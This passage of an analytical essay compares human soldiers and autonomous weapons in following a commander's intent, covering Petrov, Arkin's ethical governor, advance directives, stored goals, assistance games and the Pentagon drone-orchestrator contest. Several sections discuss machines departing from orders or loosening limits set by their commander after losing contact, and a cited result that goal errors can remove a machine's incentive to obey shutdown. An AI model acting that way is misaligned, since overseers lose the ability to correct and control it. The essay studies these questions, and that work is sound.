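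Robert Bunker, a security scholar, thinks machines have no place in mission command because people feel love, fear, camaraderie and hate, and machines do not. In the abstract of his 2020 paper in Small Wars Journal's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, he writes that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command and control. It isn't obvious that a soldier needs such feelings to notice that tanks are going the wrong way. They probably matter more when a soldier has to risk a career by departing from an order, or spare a crew that has surrendered.

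AUSA, the association that published the paper, quotes Bunker in a notice giving a historical reason too: "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems." An army could rewrite a doctrine that left robots out because nobody had thought of them. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme to bring robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle", mainly so that soldiers don't have to spend all their attention on operating them. Having this aim doesn't show that a robot can understand an order.

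### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known example of a soldier who distrusted a machine is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose story Scharre tells in detail in *Army of None*. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The system gave its warning the highest confidence level, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to respond. Petrov wondered why the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, when a real surprise attack would be enormous. He telephoned the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. He still put the chance of a real attack at about one in two, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches, and according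 to RFE/RL, the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

Petrov showed several of the abilities from the bridge example when he delayed, asked another source, and noticed that the warning made no sense as an enemy plan. It is harder to say whether he was following intent. According to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), his orders were to report the satellite data to his superiors, who would pass it up to the Soviet leader. But a warning system is meant to give true warnings, and no commander who knew that the sky was empty would have wanted Petrov to report an attack, so he passes the test for following intent.

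But Petrov didn't know the sky was empty, and his superiors might well have wanted to know that he thought the odds were even. As with the munition in the smoke, dismissing the warning at those odds made sense only if he thought starting a nuclear war by mistake was worse than failing to answer a real attack. The Soviet Union had built the system to gain a few minutes for a response, so its generals may have weighed the two mistakes differently.

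Petrov's own explanation supports this reading. In WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he recalls telling himself "I won't be the cause of World War III" and accepting that he might go to prison. Someone who thinks he is just doing what his superiors want doesn't expect prison for it. He seems to have stretched his orders, reporting a malfunction he wasn't sure of, for the sake of a value outside both the orders and the intent behind them. The alarm turned out to be false, so his choice happened to be the one his superiors would have endorsed. RFE/RL reports that they praised him at first and later reprimanded him over paperwork, but praise given after the alarm proved false is weak evidence of what they would have wanted at the time.

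Scharre says that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do, without understanding the consequences. That is true of a machine following pre-assigned rules, but a machine programmed to wait for the ground radars would have reached the same answer as Petrov. Petrov's advantage was thinking of the check that night, when nobody had written it into the system. He may also have been less alone than the popular story suggests, because an automatic alert about the five missiles had already gone to the general staff. People tell this story because there were no missiles, and if there had been, historians would cite the same hunch as a terrible failure of judgement.

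### The girl with the goats

Scharre's other example comes from his own service as a US Army Ranger, before he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In the spring of 2004, he was with a sniper team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan, watching for Taliban fighters crossing over. After daybreak a farmer spotted the team. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the soldiers, glancing at them often. They later realised that the chirping they had taken for her whistling was a radio, and that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters came soon afterwards, and the gunfight brought out the whole village. The team had to call for extraction, which ended the day's mission.

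Scharre reads the laws of war as allowing the team to kill the girl, because they set no minimum age for a combatant and she was taking part in the fighting. When the team talked it over later, nobody raised the idea of killing her. According to Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk by Scharre, the team discussed what to do if another civilian came up the mountain. They thought they might hold the person and search for a radio, so that they would at least know whether someone had given them away.

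No order told the team to shoot, so they overrode nothing. Leaving the girl alone hurt the mission in the narrow sense, because the team lost its position. But it probably served the commander's wider aims, since an army that needs villagers on its side doesn't want to kill their children. One could therefore say that not shooting children was a limit the commander left unstated. But the soldiers didn't work that out from the commander's aims. Like Petrov, they acted on a value of their own, which happened to fit the intent. They thought that shooting a small child was wrong, and would presumably have thought so under a commander who disagreed.

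Scharre argues that a robot programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked the girl. That is true, but a robot could also be programmed never to fire on small children, a rule that is easy to state even if a weapon might struggle to apply it. In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre asks how anyone would begin to write down ahead of time the difference between what is legal and what is right. This is a better argument, because rules written in advance can't cover cases that nobody has thought of yet. A rule against shooting children would have spared the girl, but it would not have produced the idea of searching the next visitor for a radio, which came up in the team's discussion afterwards.

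In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) build a general argument on cases of this kind. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. They argue that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier, probably carrying a message, run along the top of a trench while holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

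Soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, which lead them to kill people the law protects. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this is a problem for arguments from compassion, and they base their own case on choice instead. They argue that a human's decision stays open until the last moment, whatever the person's motives, whereas a machine fixes the outcome. They draw on the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who thinks such machines lack the ability to do otherwise. Their argument is meant to hold even if autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers do.

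Orwell's commander presumably wanted the messenger stopped, so when Orwell spared him he failed, in a small way, to follow intent, and this may have hurt his own side. The example is therefore awkward for anyone who prefers soldiers because they follow intent. A defender of human soldiers can value both their grasp of the commander's purpose and their freedom to ignore it, but a commander whose soldiers use that freedom more may be less able to rely on them to carry out that purpose.

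### A case built on a mistake

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from a decision Ramos got wrong, whereas most arguments for human judgement feature a soldier who got it right. In August 2009, he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through high-powered scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

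Ramos says AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. It compares pixels with patterns it has learned, while soldiers infer what people intend from the whole scene. He gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He doesn't think more data or computing power will solve this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean.

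His story is poor evidence that humans choose better. An experienced leader had excellent information and several reports that agreed, yet he gave an order that no commander would have endorsed. A defender of machines could use the same story, and showing whether humans or machines choose better would require comparing many decisions. Ramos is more persuasive about what happened next, when a person who understood what he had done answered for it.

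Ramos's exception for uncluttered places also does not account for the kind of failure at the south bridge. A narrow bridge with only tanks on it is about as uncluttered as ground combat gets. The munition recognises its target but still does the wrong thing, because it cannot determine whether the attack still serves the order's purpose. An army could follow Ramos's advice and use autonomous weapons only in empty seas and open skies, and the weapons could still carry out orders that no longer serve their purpose.

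### The same choices for no reason

These arguments contain two different claims. The first is that human soldiers make better choices than machines. Anyone can test this by counting the mistakes each makes, and it may stop being true as machines improve. The second is that a machine would still lack something even if it made exactly the same choices as a good soldier, so engineering machines to choose targets better would not answer it.

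Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also defend this second claim. They start from the just war tradition, which since Augustine has required those who go to war to have the right intention, and extend that requirement to the individual fighter. They think it matters that someone who kills in a just war acts for the reasons that justify the killing. They argue that a machine cannot do this because it doesn't act for reasons at all. Some philosophers hold that acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act, while others hold that the fact must strike the agent as important. Purves and his co-authors think that AI can meet neither requirement.

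Purves and his co-authors imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights on the just side and kills only lawful targets, but never sees the harm he does to people as a reason against doing it. He isn't cruel, and his record may be as good as anyone's. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him to kill. Purves and his co-authors think this unease is justified, and that an autonomous weapon deserves the same response because it is equally unmoved by what it does. They also compare autonomous weapons to a soldier who fights in a just war out of racism.

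Purves and his co-authors compare deploying autonomous weapons to sending large numbers of sociopaths to war. One could object that armies already contain some sociopaths, since they are hard to screen out. Purves and his co-authors reply that expecting a few to slip through is different from adopting a policy of sending many.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, rejects the idea that weapons need intentions. Rifles and cruise missiles have none, he writes, and intent has always belonged to the people who authorise force. He doesn't think machines are moral, and says they can neither recognise mercy nor seek revenge. But he doesn't think a weapon has to be moral, provided that a commander takes responsibility for it. Purves and his co-authors would answer that a rifle doesn't choose whom to kill. They accept a strange implication of their view, that a mine able to tell soldiers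 from civilians would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the discriminating mine chooses its victims. They add that the discriminating mine might still be the better one to use, since it would spare civilians.

They make the same concession about autonomous weapons in general. Their objection always counts against using such a weapon for life-and-death decisions, but other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapon made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They therefore don't argue for an absolute ban, and even on their view, much depends on how often the weapons and the soldiers make mistakes.

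For a commander who only wants the order's purpose served, the second claim makes no difference. If an improved munition let the column cross the south bridge, the brigade would get its empty town and the tank crews would live, whatever went on inside the munition. It is also easy to give too much credit to the section leader at the other bridge, who may be thinking only about the town and not about the people in the tanks. The difference that matters to Purves and his co-authors is that the section leader can treat those lives as a reason.

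### When armies take the latitude away

The case for human soldiers assumes that their army lets them use these abilities. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, warn that new technology may lead senior leaders to centralise decisions and could end mission command. A commander who can see the whole battlefield and talk to almost every unit may start directing each unit's moves instead of coaching subordinates.

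Simonetti and Tripodi compare two armoured advances. When Germany invaded France in 1940, its 7th Panzer Division made many of its own decisions, and its superiors didn't have the technology to control it in detail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the whole chain of command could watch the US 1st Marine Division from afar, and the division's commander had freedom only because his superiors chose to give it to him. They report that superiors in Afghanistan often withheld that freedom, and that in many cases the theatre commander had to approve targets even when a squad or platoon was carrying out the operation.

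Tighter control is sometimes sensible, but it weakens the comparison between soldiers and machines, because a squad that may fire only at what a distant general approves uses few of the seven abilities. Its members can still think and refuse an unlawful order, but they may get worse at thinking for themselves. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that moral judgement depends on practice, and warns that it may decline when checklists and algorithmic prompts replace it. The Prussian Cabinet Order of 1858 contained a similar warning.

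The radio at the north bridge fails at two in the morning whether or not the army has prepared its soldiers for it. A section leader who has spent years waiting for permission now has nobody to ask, and has orders to stop every armoured vehicle until dawn. Obeying is the safest choice for the section leader's career, but it will leave a burning column on both bridges.

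## The case that machines can adapt to changed orders

If engineers could give the munition at the south bridge a usable version of the brigade's purpose, it could depart from an order that events have overtaken without the career concerns that might hold back the section leader. That munition is also very limited. Four better designs, each leaving more decisions to the machine than the last, could change what happens at three in the morning.

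### Rules that people can change

Air-defence crews have long worked under rules that a commander can tighten or relax while they are on duty. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander who learns that friendly helicopters are about to cross a sector can switch the batteries there to hold with one short message, and switch them back once the helicopters have gone.

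An autonomous weapon with the same three settings, and a target profile that people can edit in flight, could handle a new order about as well as any design can, because the person who sends the change has already done the thinking. If the radio at the south bridge were working, an officer who heard at three that the enemy was leaving could send "hold", and the column would drive away. But the munition would depend on that officer to notice that an order had been overtaken by events or was self-defeating. If the order became unworkable, none of the three settings would give the munition anything else to do.

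In the example, the radio has been dead since two, so the munition stays on its last setting. A planner could add a rule that switches it to hold after half an hour without contact. That would spare the column, but the enemy could then easily open the bridge by jamming the radio to turn the munition off. A brigade worried about jamming would leave that rule out, and the munition would still strike the column. Critics can fairly object that this design leaves the judgement with a person at the other end of a radio link, so the munition can't adapt to changed orders once the link fails.

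Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted to put more of the restraint inside the weapon. He developed his proposal with US Army funding and published it in 2009 as a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Its main component is the ethical governor, named after the device that limited the speed of James Watt's steam engines. It sits between the weapon and the software that chooses an action. When the software proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions, drawn mainly from the laws of war, and a list of obligations, drawn from the rules of engagement and the mission's orders. The weapon may fire only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep this harm proportionate to the value of the target.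 In a simulation by Arkin and his colleagues, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stopped it from firing because of their location.

Another component, the ethical adaptor, tightens the rules during a mission. It compares the damage from each strike with the estimate made beforehand and adds any excess to a running score, which Arkin called guilt. As the score passes set thresholds, the adaptor takes weapons out of use. The score never falls during a mission, so the robot can only become more restrained.

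None of this would save the column at the south bridge. The munition's orders oblige it to attack armoured vehicles, nothing prohibits attacking retreating tanks, and there are no civilians to harm, so the governor would let it fire. Arkin could reasonably say that this isn't a failure, because he set out to make robots obey the law better than soldiers do, and the column is a lawful target. But a commander can't learn from a legality check that an order no longer serves its purpose.

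### Directives written in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers weapons that are out of contact or act too fast for people to supervise. She adapts the advance care directive from medicine. Patients began writing these directives in the 1970s to record which treatments, such as tube feeding near the end of life, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. In Devitt's military version, the advance control directive, a commander authorises a set of actions for a period without contact and accepts responsibility for them.

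Most of the effort goes into preparing the directive. Commanders would rehearse with the system in simulations that run at a human pace. Devitt would slow down the simulation for a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, and speed it up for an undersea vehicle whose patrol is mostly uneventful. Commanders would also need all the relevant facts. Misleading or incomplete information can undermine a patient's directive, and Devitt thinks a commander who is given only some of the facts has not really made the decision either.

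The brigade's staff could simulate the munition's night mission a few hundred times before launch. If the enemy abandoned the town in a handful of those runs, somebody would see the munition diving on a retreating column and ask whether the commander wanted that. This would be a real improvement on the example, in which the planner worked alone and never thought of a retreat. But it would work only if whoever built the simulation had allowed the enemy to retreat.

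Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has performed poorly. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes fast and no conversation covers everything that might happen. She says anyone planning to send autonomous systems into a confusing war should take this seriously. She hopes that machines are more limited than patients, and that people may therefore be able to plan adequately for some of the machines' functions.

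She also writes that the system will not be capable of "changing its mind about the agreement" or departing from the actions the agreement authorises. This lets commanders know what they are answering for, but it rules out disciplined initiative. Critics can also point out that relatives and doctors at the bedside can interpret a patient's directive when it doesn't quite fit the situation, while nobody can do that for the munition's directive.

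### A stored goal

Engineers can give a machine the goal as well as the actions, and let it find new actions when the old ones stop working. Planning software describes each possible action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. As the machine acts, the software keeps checking whether the remaining steps still lead to the goal, and searches again if they don't. In the early 1970s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute gave their robot Shakey a program that could skip steps in a plan if their results were already in place, so Shakey could detect, in a limited way, that an instruction was no longer needed.

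Suppose the planner gives the munition the goal "no enemy reserves in the town at dawn". At three o'clock the munition predicts that if it does nothing, the vehicles will drive away, leaving the town empty, so a strike would add nothing. The same goal would lead it to attack the lorries full of infantry that came at midnight, if its sensors could detect the soldiers inside. If the reserves headed for a ford because the south bridge had collapsed, the munition could move to the ford.

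Replanning therefore deals well with unworkable orders. It also deals with overtaken orders when they are no longer needed because the machine's goal is already met. Self-defeating orders are harder. The munition would have to predict that, after a strike, crews stuck behind the burning wreck would turn round and fight, bringing the enemy back into the town. That takes a model of how frightened soldiers behave as well as of where vehicles can go.

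Critics can reply that a stored goal is another order, which can also become outdated. Suppose that at half past two the division decides to bypass the town. The brigade would now want the enemy's reserves to drive into the town, where they would be out of the way of the fighting further north. The munition has no information about the change, so it will use every method it can find to keep them out. A section leader who knew that the wider purpose was to keep the division moving north, and who saw its vehicles streaming past the town, might realise that the plan had changed. Engineers could store that wider purpose as well, but a wider goal gives the machine more ways to pursue it, including some that the commander would strongly oppose.

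Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns that a machine optimising for a goal that includes only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. The brigade commander cares about the road, the bridge and the town's water supply, but the stored goal includes none of them. If the army let the munition remove targets but never add them, it would miss the lorries and the ford but still spare the column.

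### An unapproved detour

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want armies to include machines with stored goals in mission command. They credit Devitt with the phrase in their title but use it differently. Devitt's commander authorises particular actions beforehand, whereas theirs states an intent and lets the machine choose actions within limits. They propose this as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a common demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. They take that demand to mean that a person directly oversees the machine and can intervene. They object that such oversight needs a link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up much of the speed armies want from autonomy.

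They explain the idea with an invented story about an unarmed ground vehicle. A badly wounded soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences make sending an aircraft too dangerous. The commander gives the vehicle a spoken order to take the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one that runs partly under trees. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, to report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

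On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports this to the commander. It then comes to a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, so it sends a message asking for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. Partway round, it regains contact, the commander approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

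The vehicle does what a good driver would do. It can no longer carry out its order as given, it cannot reach the commander, and the alternative serves the purpose of getting a casualty to surgery unseen and without much delay. Hepworth and his co-authors use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines. As they summarise it, Bunker answered "yes" for risk acceptance and competence, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four "yes and no" answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust cannot apply, because the machine does not trust anyone in return.

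A story can show that an idea makes sense, but not that a real machine would judge well, because the vehicle's good judgement was written into it. By the paper's own account, researchers have neither measured nor even defined what it would be for a machine to understand an intent. The story also makes the vehicle's decision easier, because the commander's reason for choosing 5% doesn't matter. Suppose friendly artillery was due to shell the far side of the wood shortly after the vehicle should have passed. The limit would then serve to keep the vehicle clear of the shelling, and a vehicle that relaxed it to save the casualty might drive the casualty into the barrage.

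Whether a change loosens or tightens a machine's limits matters more when the machine is armed. When the vehicle loses contact, it gains more freedom and may relax limits that its commander set. A munition with the same design might start searching for targets outside its assigned area because its radio had failed. Diplomats want to prevent this when they propose that weapons should be unable to change their own mission parameters. An army could allow this freedom in ambulances and supply trucks without allowing it in weapons.

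DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* describes a weapons procurement programme called Swarm Forge, in which officials ask for swarms that need "minimal operator intervention" but remain under "meaningful human command". They also want drones that can learn in the field, so that the confidence needed to classify a target can change during a mission. The quoted requirements don't specify how much of that change a person must approve.

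### A machine that is unsure of the goal

Russell's answer to badly stated goals is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues described a framework now known as assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine are both rewarded according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine must infer this from the person's words and actions, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. The framework was not a proposal for weapons, and Russell campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

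A munition on this design would use a probability, *p*, that the purpose of its order still stands. For the bridge, *p* is the probability that the commander, knowing the facts, would want the vehicles hit. People also assign a value to each result, and the munition takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. The values below are invented. Asking subtracts 1, because a radio call takes time and may give away the munition's position.

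| Action | Purpose stands | Purpose has lapsed | Average when *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | +10 | −40 | 0 |
| Hold | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Ask, then do what the commander wants | +9 | −1 | 7 |

On average, striking scores 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40 and holding scores −5*p*, so striking is better when *p* is above 40/55, or about 0.73. A default to hold fire when unsure would use the same kind of threshold. But this munition can also revise *p* as it gets new information and calculate whether a question is worth asking.

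When *p* is 0.8, the munition would strike if it could not ask, for an average score of 0. If it can ask, it scores 10 the eight times in ten that the purpose still stands and 0 the two times that the purpose has lapsed. That averages 8, or 7 after subtracting the point for asking. With these values, asking is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 0.07 and 0.975, so the munition would nearly always ask before diving.

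Cutting the link removes that option, and the munition's average score at 0.8 falls from 7 to 0. The loss peaks at nearly 10 points at the threshold of 0.73, where the munition has the least basis for choosing by itself. Even a poor link would help. If calls got through half the time, trying to ask at 0.8 would score 3 on average, provided the column was slow enough for the munition to wait.

The munition can also update *p* using what its sensors detect. Suppose its designers estimate that it would detect vehicles leaving the town 5% of the time if the commander wanted them hit, and 60% of the time if not. If *p* starts at 0.8, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives a new value of (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.25. This is well below the threshold, so the munition does not attack the column, even without a working radio or a rule about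 retreats.

Silence can also be evidence, because on a working link a commander who no longer wanted the strike would probably have called it off. If such a commander had a 90% chance of calling by three o'clock, hearing nothing by then would raise *p* from 0.8 to about 0.976, just enough for the munition to strike without asking. On a dead link, hearing nothing should leave *p* where it was. A munition that failed to detect the broken link would raise *p* anyway, and could then strike without asking because nobody had been able to reach it.

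This design treats a new order as very strong evidence of what the commander wants. It can respond to overtaken and self-defeating orders when there is a visible sign of the change, such as the direction of the column. For an unworkable order, it would also need planning software to suggest an alternative. It can also assign probabilities to whether the commander wants the retreating tanks destroyed or just wants them gone, and ask before take-off, when an answer is easy to get.

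The obvious criticism is that people still supply the numbers. If the designers thought that enemy tanks often came out of the town to attack the brigade's flank, they might replace the 5% with 45%. The same column would then leave *p* at 0.75, and the munition would strike. The values matter just as much. A commander who minded a wrongful strike much less might score it at −4 instead of −40, which would lower the threshold to about 0.21. The munition would then attack even after the evidence had brought *p* down to 0.25.

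Few officers could say whether a wrongful strike should score −40 or −30. Staff could instead ask how sure the commander would want to be before the munition attacked. An officer might answer "about three-quarters", which is enough to choose between striking and holding. That figure doesn't determine when the munition should ask a person, and it may be out of date by three o'clock, when the brigade has nearly won. But a soldier also has to weigh the risk of wrongly striking against that of wrongly holding, usually without telling anyone how.

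The list of possible goals is a more serious weakness. If the designers leave out what the commander wants, the munition can't learn it from any amount of evidence. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such programming errors can remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command, because it no longer treats the command as useful information. An enemy can also plant evidence. A column that knew how the munition worked might drive out of the town, wait until the munition no longer treated it as a target, and come back. The same trick could fool the section leader, but it might not work a second time.

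### Intent in plain language

Adjustable rules, stored goals and probabilities all need someone to turn the commander's words into a form the machine can use. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could do this. The commander speaks or types an order, and the model breaks it into tasks with areas, times, types of target and conditions for stopping. Other software checks whether the vehicles can carry out the tasks. The commander then reads the result and approves or corrects it.

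The brigade commander might order that no armour cross either bridge before dawn, because the enemy's reserves must stay out of the town until the brigade enters. A good model would detect that this reason applies to vehicles entering the town, and could request instructions for vehicles leaving it, as a sensible section leader might at the evening briefing. It might also request confirmation of whether the order covers lorries full of infantry. Either request could lead the commander to correct the order while the radio still works.

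How far the munition can adapt later depends on where the model is. If the model stays at headquarters, the munition takes off with better pre-assigned rules but cannot adapt further once the link fails. If the model is on board, it can compare the order with what the sensors detect at three o'clock. In principle this covers all four kinds of change. The model could accept a new order in ordinary speech, suggest another way when the first is impossible, and stop when the purpose has lapsed or the task would defeat that purpose. Schieman thought that abstract rules such as "take all reasonable precautions" needed an interpreter, and a language model might be able to serve as one. Its reliability would need to be tested, and a commander would find it harder to predict what such a weapon will do.

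Critics can object that a fluent translation hides mistakes. The model might read the order back in perfect English but produce tasks that mean something slightly different, so the commander would approve one order and the drones would carry out another. Engineers could reduce this risk by generating the read-back from the tasks themselves. Even then, "no armoured vehicle crosses before dawn" would sound right to a commander who was thinking only of vehicles arriving, and the misunderstanding would remain in both the read-back and the tasks.

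According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, several defence officials stressed that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how drones behave. That would make the drones more predictable, but it would also rule out running the model on board, the only arrangement that would let a drone reinterpret an order after losing its communications link.

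### The orchestrator prize

The Pentagon is offering companies up to $100 million to build an "orchestrator", software that can turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" by a fleet of drones and uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened the competition on 13 January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wants people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. Companies work through a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and those that cannot complete one are eliminated.

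The organisers expect the link to fail. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reported that their guidance requires the software to work with intermittent connections, and perhaps eventually with no connection to the cloud. The software must also show operators realistically what they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". This would help the officer at brigade headquarters, who might otherwise send "hold" at three o'clock and assume the munition had received it.

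At least one participant has accepted only the narrower role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the work who said OpenAI's technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Google left the contest in February after its submission succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

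The Pentagon has not yet published any results. On 19 November it announced that the programme had advanced. It will release the results when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

Those results may be weaker evidence about intent than the launch announcement suggests. Breaking Defense quotes two of the sample orders the software must carry out. One is to place five craft "in echelon left", a formation. The other is for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Both are tasks in plain English, and the second is also a pre-assigned rule. Neither gives a reason, so software could carry out both perfectly and still have no basis for deciding what to do if a threat crossed Line Bravo while heading home.

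## The case that human judgement fails too

An officer who knows the reason for an order may still ignore that reason when the plan breaks down. People who doubt human judgement have better evidence of this than the story of Ramos's mistaken order to fire, including decades of psychology research and an experiment that tested whether US Army officers could follow their own commander's intent.

### The soldier in the comparison

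Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who doesn't exist. This soldier sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions, and reliably does what he decides.

Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. Two children are pointing realistic toy guns at a soldier, and their mother is frightened. Human Rights Watch thinks a soldier could recognise the fear and the game, while a machine might shoot. Heller agrees that a soldier could get this right. He then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, that the boys are fifteen, and that there is fighting all around. This soldier might mistake the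 mother's fear for anger or the game for an attack, or might pull the trigger by reflex. In the same way, the section leader at the north bridge could have all seven abilities that might be needed there and still fail to use them on the night.

Heller's evidence includes an experiment in which operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system watched aircraft appear on their screens and decided whether to attack them. When the signs about an aircraft conflicted, the operators relied too much on the early ones, so their mistakes depended on the order in which the signs appeared. Psychologists call this anchoring. A section leader who has spent the evening expecting enemy reserves might similarly mistake the first armoured vehicles to appear at three in the morning for those reserves, whichever way they are going.

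Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, has led armed forces to kill many civilians. Heller cites the captain of the warship USS Vincennes, who mistook an approaching Iranian airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down with 290 people on board, although the crew had considered more than once that it might be civilian. He also cites a 2021 US drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, because the operators were expecting a car bomb and ignored signs that they were watching something else.

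Exhaustion makes all this worse. Simulated combat with little sleep lowered experienced Army Rangers' and Navy SEALs' scores on tests of attention, memory and reasoning by more than alcohol intoxication would have. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. This is worrying if we count on soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

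Experience and training may not help much. In a realistic simulation, naval officers judging the threat from incoming aircraft showed several of these biases, and experienced officers showed them as much as trainees did. A review for the US Army concluded that soldiers in combat often wouldn't have time for techniques for countering bias, such as considering the opposite of what they are about to do.

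Heller collected this evidence to show that soldiers break the laws of war, so not all of it bears on intent. For example, he reports that a quarter of the soldiers in one army simulation couldn't hit six targets out of ten, but a soldier who shoots badly may understand an order perfectly. Anchoring, confirmation bias and exhaustion are more relevant. To notice that an order no longer fits the situation, a soldier has to take in evidence that doesn't match the plan, and people in these studies did that badly.

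### The reply to Heller

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that critics believe in this ideal soldier. They know of no objection to autonomous weapons that depends on people being mostly good in war. Their concern is that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone, whereas a soldier can, even one who is tired and often wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a similar claim, that a machine would lack something even if it made the same choices as a good soldier, and evidence about soldiers' mistakes can't refute it.

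Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He cited a company's own figure of 94.78% accuracy as evidence that computers recognise objects well. His evidence that machines could tell real guns from fake ones was a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic would rather judge these systems by what they do in war. They point to Project Maven, a US targeting programme in which one person may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. That is 45 seconds per target, which leaves little room for human judgement. They also warn that a weapon trained on limited data may fail when the battlefield differs even slightly from those data.

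Heller's answer in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) is that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but might take decades to meet it in close fighting in cities, or never do so. That is more cautious than his 2023 article, in which he called it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers.

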